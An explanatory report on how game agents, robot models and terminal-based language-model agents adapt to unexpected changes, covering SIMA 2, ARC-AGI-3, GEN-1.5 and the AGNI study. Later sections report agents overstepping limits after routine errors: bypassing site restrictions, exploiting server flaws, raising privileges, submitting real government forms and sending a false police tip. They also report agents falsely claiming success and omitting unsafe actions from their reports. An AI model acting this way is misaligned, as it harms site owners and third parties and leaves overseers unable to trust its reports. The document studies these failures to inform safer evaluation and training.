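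The researchers then tested SIMA 2 in two unfamiliar games, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained relatively little about it, whereas the web is full of text and pictures about Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 completed two. Each task had 15 starting worlds, so the count of 26 does not show how reliably SIMA 2 performed.

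People who had gaming experience but had never played these titles also struggled at first, succeeding in about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team describes its agent as approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. People learned the rules within two or three tasks, so the researchers counted only their first attempts.

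In a third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, the player clears slime with a suction tool. SIMA 2 read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the mouse button. A policy trained only to copy key presses in other games would have had no obvious way to connect those words to that action. Following a person's instructions, SIMA 2 completed the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game.

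Fine-tuning reduced some of the model's general ability. SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on difficult science questions. The paper describes these losses as modest, and they are small compared with those of models that can no longer produce text after training on actions. But it is still worth preserving as much general knowledge as possible in an agent that relies on it to replan.

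#### Learning from its own attempts

The researchers also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. It initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

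The same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what the judge rewards. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of attempts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which people told the agent what to do in a new game of ASKA. The version that had practised got much further than the original, building a shelter within an hour.

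This process changes the model's weights, so it prepares the agent for later attempts more than it helps with a surprise in the current one. It can also improve behaviour in settings where the agent has not practised. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes.

### Games with unexplained rules

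*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Some actions move objects or change mechanisms, and the player must discover which ones matter. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

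An agent's score depends on how many actions it uses. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. One that takes five times as many earns 4%, and the official test stops the agent at that number of actions. Later levels count more toward the score.

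Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that most people can solve them all. The baseline for actions also leaves out people who failed the level.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later gave GPT-5.5, the model in most of the RoboFoundry tests, a score of 0.43%. Scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's results list shows:

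| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (fixed puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |

In the fixed puzzles, the solver works out a rule from given examples. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small did well on these puzzles but poorly in the games, where they had to choose actions that would reveal the rule.

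#### The effect of memory

Memory explains part of the rise. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol when the software also kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

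ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the effect with a newer model. With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it was set to reason. When the software kept the model's reasoning, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across all settings, including no reasoning. An agent that loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves has to work out the rules again from its notes, and may repeat experiments it has already done.

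The two set-ups make it harder to compare companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the special set-up to score 100%. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepts such set-ups if they are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark.

Vision may have contributed to the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level. The public games are easier than the official ones, so the two results are not directly comparable. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that vision was not the main obstacle. Hand-built software around Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game while the model received the same images, but the software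 did not help on another game.

#### Checking predictions against results

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept a compact list of object positions, suspected rules and planned moves. In another set-up, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and the guards' movements. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, making the detection step of the loop explicit.

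These results are good evidence that foundation models can discover unfamiliar rules by acting. But the games are easier than a kitchen, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and nothing changes while the model is thinking. It is also clear from the start that the model has to discover the rules. A robot in a familiar kitchen gets no such warning, and must first notice that something it relied on is no longer true.

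### Learning from one demonstration

A robot can also adapt when someone shows it what to do. In August 2026 Generalist AI announced a model that does this without further training. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* says the model's input covers 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. This input can include a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, recorded by a person with handheld grippers or by a robot. The rest is what the robot is observing now.

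The model chooses actions A from π(A | o, D), where o is the observation and D is the demonstration. Replacing D changes the robot's behaviour at once. This is in-context adaptation driven by a demonstration as well as by the robot's own recent experience.

Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average after one demonstration. Fine-tuning with just ten weight updates, using five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations per task), raised this to 83%. Skills learned from a single demonstration were more brittle than fine-tuned ones, though the robot could sometimes cope with disturbances and recover from mistakes.

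Generalist AI did not train the model specifically to learn from examples in its input. The company suggests, as one possible explanation, that the ability comes from repetition in the training recordings. Someone packing boxes does nearly the same thing many times, so a model can better predict the next movement by using the previous cycle as a guide. If so, the robot may treat a demonstration as the previous cycle of its own task.

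The model can also combine demonstrations. After seeing one recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out, the robot did both in sequence, adding movements that neither recording contained. The real robot also did a task from just a simulator demonstration, although the training data included no simulations.

These are the company's own results, on tasks it selected. The 59% also does not measure how much the robot learned from the demonstration, since GEN-1.5 might sometimes open a jar just because one is in front of it. Running the same tasks with no demonstration, or with one for a different task, would separate the two effects.

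A robot usually has no demonstration to follow when its path is blocked or a tool breaks. Generalist AI shows some examples of a robot dealing with such obstacles. After a single weight update on recordings of someone putting a block in a bowl, the robot could remove a sheet of paper covering the bowl, and it sometimes put the paper back afterwards. When a Lego brick stuck to the fingers of one gripper, the robot pulled it off with the other. The company says that, as far as it knows, its training data contained no task like the one with the paper. It also found that improvisation became more common with less fine-tuning, perhaps because a lightly tuned model keeps more of its earlier behaviours. But it gives no success rates for these obstacles, so it is unclear how often the robot can overcome them.

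## Language-model agents when the environment is secretly changed

Measuring how often a robot overcomes unexpected obstacles is slow on real hardware. Software agents are easier to study because a computer can recreate the same obstacle exactly for hundreds of attempts. Singh and colleagues used this repeatability to measure how well language models cope when something about their computer has secretly changed. Their agents work in a terminal, a text window in which they type commands and read the replies. The results therefore cover planning and replanning in text, but not interpreting camera images or moving an arm.

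### Finding an assumption and breaking it

Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI) changes a task's environment without telling the agent. Each task has an instruction I, an environment E (the files, tools and settings of a self-contained virtual computer) and a grader G, a program that checks the result. AGNI replaces E with an altered environment E′ and keeps I and G the same.

In one example from the paper, an agent saves its output in a folder called "workspace". GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes. GPT-5.5 then reads those attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as that the folder accepts new files. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, such as making the folder read-only. Finally, it builds the altered environment and writes a new solution that works there, perhaps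 by restoring write access before saving the file.

AGNI keeps the altered task only if it passes these checks:

- The new solution passes the grader, so the task is still possible.
- The original solution fails, so the change matters.
- GPT-5.5, without being told about the change, passes in at least one of eight fresh attempts.
- Every attempt that passes shows the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt tries to cheat the grader.

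These checks make AGNI a test of adaptation, unlike most of the robot stress tests. They also exclude the hardest changes, because AGNI discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame.

### Agents that met the same change

In one task, the agent must count how many lines in a set of log files contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered files store the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters. An ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing and produces no error message.

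GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 both got counts of zero at first and treated them as suspect. GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding, converted the text and counted again, reporting the correct totals of 4, 3 and 8. GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, repeated similar searches and concluded that the logs contained none of the words.

The same model can succeed in one run and fail in another. Each row below shows two runs of one model, GPT-OSS-120B in the first two rows and GPT-5.5 in the last.

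| Task | Secret change | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the tool that installs Python packages | A setting stops the tool from looking for packages | Found the setting and removed it | Blamed the Python version and stopped |
| Write one file for each of three software releases | The input list repeats its heading line | Read the list and skipped the heading | Left a fourth file in place and declared the task complete |
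| Build a login service | A setting asks for a database file that does not exist | Started the service, read the error and corrected the setting | Checked that the program file existed but never ran it |

At the end of the failed runs, the agent checked only for a sign that usually goes with success, such as the existence of a file, instead of testing whether the program did what the user wanted.

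### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of original and altered tasks: 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted every task five times. The table gives success rates in per cent, before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
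| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

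The average adaptation gaps are 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points, so the models lost between 29% and 41% of their original success.

A model's score on the original tasks partly predicts its score on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, the same four models did best on both, but in a different order. GPT-5.4-mini was 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks and 12 points behind it on the altered ones.

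More reasoning usually helped. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned at high effort instead of low, its success rate on the altered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but it also improved on the original tasks, so its adaptation gap shrank by only 4 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

These averages do not estimate how often an ordinary software update would defeat an agent, because every change had to break a working solution and the researchers chose a mix of low, medium and high difficulty. When they asked GPT-5.5 to rate how plausible each change was, it gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

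Building the test from GPT-5.5's own runs affects its score in two opposing ways. The changes target GPT-5.5's habits, which should lower the score, but AGNI kept only changes that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once, which should raise it. The other models usually ran into the same obstacles. Between 90.7% and 99.0% of their runs on altered tasks used the part of the computer that had changed, and at most 2.7% of their successful runs avoided it.

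The seven models include none from Anthropic or Google, and none from OpenAI newer than GPT-5.5. Newer models have improved so much on the ARC-AGI-3 games that the best current ones may lose much less than these seven did. This is only a guess until someone tests them, because AGNI, unlike those games, gives no hint that there is anything to discover.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues ran the altered tasks again with a description of the change in the instruction, but no advice on what to do about it. They measured the share of the lost success that came back:

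recovered share = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

On the Endless Terminals tasks, models that were told what had changed regained an average of 71.7% of their lost success, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. A model with the average loss of 30.7 points would regain about 22 points and remain about 9 points short. Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents assumes that an agent knows what has changed, and in these tests giving models that knowledge restored most of their lost success.

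The agents had often seen evidence of the change even when nobody told them about it. GPT-5.5 labelled every step of the runs on altered tasks for whether the agent had recognised that something was unexpected, diagnosed the cause, and revised its strategy in a way that got past the obstacle. The last row of this table gives the success rates from the main test.

| Share of runs on altered tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
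|---|---|---|
| Recognised something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the grader | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models noticed trouble equally often. Grok-4.20 lost about 25 points between noticing and diagnosing, its largest loss, then 8 between diagnosing and revising, and 12 between revising and finishing the task.

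An agent that hasn't diagnosed why it failed has little to guide it except its previous attempt. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a trivial variation on it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, Grok-4.20 repeated again on the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Other runs ended too soon. Mistral-Large-3 finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of runs.

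Every model did better when it diagnosed the cause before revising its approach. GPT-5.5 passed 96% of the runs in which it diagnosed the cause first, and 68% of those in which it got past the obstacle without a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 passed 64% and 20%, respectively. These differences do not prove that diagnosis causes success, because a change that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to handle.

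The comparison is also uneven because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. The labels depend partly on the reasoning an agent writes down, so they may miss some diagnoses that Grok-4.20 made but never stated. But reasoning cannot explain the whole gap between them, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the altered Endless Terminals tasks.

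### Training on altered environments

The researchers next tried to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to adapt. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the more successful ones more likely. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it passed the grader and 0 if it did not.

They built three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. The first contained only original tasks. The other two were half original and half altered. In one, the altered tasks were made from different tasks than those in the original half. In the other, they were made from the same tasks, so each task appeared in both versions. The table gives results for the smaller model on the 140 Endless Terminals pairs, none of which appeared in training. The last column divides success on the altered tasks by success on the original ones.

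| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Altered | Gap in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, with altered versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, with altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
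| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the model's success rate but not the share of that success it kept when the environment changed. That share was a fifth both before and after training, so the gap in percentage points between original and altered tasks widened. Adding altered environments to the training raised success on the altered tasks from 11.1% to 29.5% without harming performance on the original ones. This is the software counterpart of domain randomisation, except that the variations target assumptions the agent is known to make.

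ECHO did surprisingly well for a method trained only on the original tasks. It resembles GRPO but also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print after each command. It may have handled changes better because the model could compare its prediction with the actual output. Robot models that predict future images are loosely similar.

In the last row of the table, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Asking for these labels only at test time raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with them raised it to 37.9%.

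Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was much less useful. One scheme gave extra credit for trying new fixes after a diagnosis. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%. It had learned to perform the steps of adapting without adapting effectively. The best of the three schemes reached a success rate of 38.8%, barely more than the labels alone.

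The gains were also smaller on the altered TB-Lite tasks, which came from another source. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 2.7% to 5.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 2.9% to 5.5%. The larger gains on Endless Terminals may partly reflect familiarity with the kinds of changes AGNI makes, because that test used the same kinds of tasks as the training, with changes from the same pipeline. Each test also involved a single change in a fairly short task, and the researchers caution that their results do not establish reliable adaptation to several changes at once or in open-ended use.

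### When the way round an obstacle is off limits

AGNI counts restoring write access to the read-only folder as a successful adaptation. On a company's computer, someone may have locked such a folder on purpose. The error message can be identical in both cases, so an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may also bypass a limit it should respect.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents behave unsafely after running into everyday errors. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a website, and simulated four kinds of error: a missing file, a page that no longer exists, a refused permission, and a site that limits requests. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful. The researchers call unsafe behaviour under these conditions an "accidental meltdown".

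Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. Some agents searched far beyond the material they needed, while others contacted strangers, weakened security settings or opened protected information. The errors seem to have triggered this behaviour, because the same labelling procedure found only one medium-severity action and no high-severity actions in 406 successful runs without an error.

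In one run, a website kept refusing requests for a data file. The agent widened its search until it found the site owner's CV, then sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the file. In another run, the agent received a web page instead of the data it requested, processed the page as if it were data, and reported meaningless findings as a success.

In a trial run, an agent looking for a file that did not exist collected many unrelated files by the same researcher, including one that contained dangerous requests from an AI safety test. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

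#### Persistence and capability

Singh and colleagues found that models that adapted well took more additional steps after a change than models that adapted badly. Jha and colleagues found that runs with unsafe actions were longer than runs without them. Both results are plausible, since an agent that keeps exploring is more likely to find a solution and also more likely to do something unsafe. Capping the number of steps would stop some of the unsafe runs, but a preliminary analysis suggests that it would also make the agents much less useful.

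More capable models are not clearly safer in this respect. Across successive OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and across three sizes of GPT-5.4, five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became more common as capability increased. These are mostly behaviours that require technical skill, such as getting round a block on a website. More reasoning did not reduce the overall rate of unsafe behaviour either. The evidence comes from one company's models, with fairly few runs of each, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

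#### How far to trust the 64.9%

The figure applies to a particular set of difficult situations. More than half of the error runs in the main GPT-5 test involved a missing web page, and some requested files had never existed, so no legitimate approach could have worked. Most agent programs also had full access to the computer, which the researchers consider typical of how people use them.

Some of the classifications are debatable. In one scenario, the user asked for a protected file on a computer where the agent could raise its own privileges without a password. Jha and colleagues classify raising those privileges as unsafe, though a user might regard the request as permission.

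A language model did most of the labelling. Human experts agreed with it on 96.5% of the behaviours they checked, but a second language model agreed with it in only 82% of sampled runs on whether anything unsafe had happened. Even if the true rate of unsafe behaviour were much lower than the measured rate, it would still be high for agents that met only routine errors.

#### Cases on real websites

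The same pattern has appeared outside tests that deliberately introduce obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got round limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. These cases do not establish how often such behaviour occurs.

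Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents that began when something went wrong. Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, then used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or closed by accident. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

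In one of the best-known cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The cause was different in this case, as nothing had blocked the model and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample text. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's report, Trump administration officials said AI companies must now notify affected parties of such incidents.

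In an earlier assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic named two recurring problems. Claude was reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, and it tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The second problem is also a failure to adapt, because Claude did not change its behaviour when it had evidence that its surroundings were not what it assumed.

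An agent can therefore do harm by adapting too little as well as too much. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent had to message several people about their passwords. The screen did not switch to the right conversation, but the agent assumed it had and sent Mark's password to Mike.

### What a success rate leaves out

A grader that checks only the final result cannot distinguish an agent that respected a limit from one that broke it.

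| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task within its limits | 60 | 65 |
| Finishes the task by breaking a limit | 20 | 0 |
| Stops and reports the obstacle | 5 | 30 |
| Stops without a report, or falsely reports success | 15 | 5 |

Agent A has a success rate of 80% and agent B 65%. If they did equally well before the obstacles appeared, agent A also has the smaller adaptation gap. Yet agent B finishes more tasks acceptably and tells its user about most of the obstacles it could not get past, so the user can grant permission or change the task.

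The user often cannot make this distinction from the agent's report. In tests by Jha and colleagues, agents left about half of their unsafe actions out of their final reports, including 41% of the unsafe actions that succeeded. Making the distinction therefore requires someone to examine the record of what the agent did, as well as its result and summary.

Training has the same weakness if it rewards only the result. Singh and colleagues discarded altered tasks in which they saw an agent cheating, but the reward in their main training runs still depended only on whether an attempt passed the grader. An agent trained this way gets the same reward for unlocking a folder as for saving its work in a permitted place, if the grader accepts both. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has found a related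 problem in its own training and is fixing or removing environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and added software that detects and blocks unsafe web actions. In the company's tests, the software stopped every reported case, but this is weak evidence that it would stop workarounds nobody has seen yet. The company does not expect alignment training to be enough on its own.

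Singh and colleagues suggest using controlled environments to test whether agents respect access limits, for example by planting a tempting resource that the agent is not supposed to open. They also propose testing whether an agent abandons a strategy as evidence against it builds up. AGNI currently discards every altered task that has no solution, so it would need a different selection rule to test whether an agent knows when to give up.
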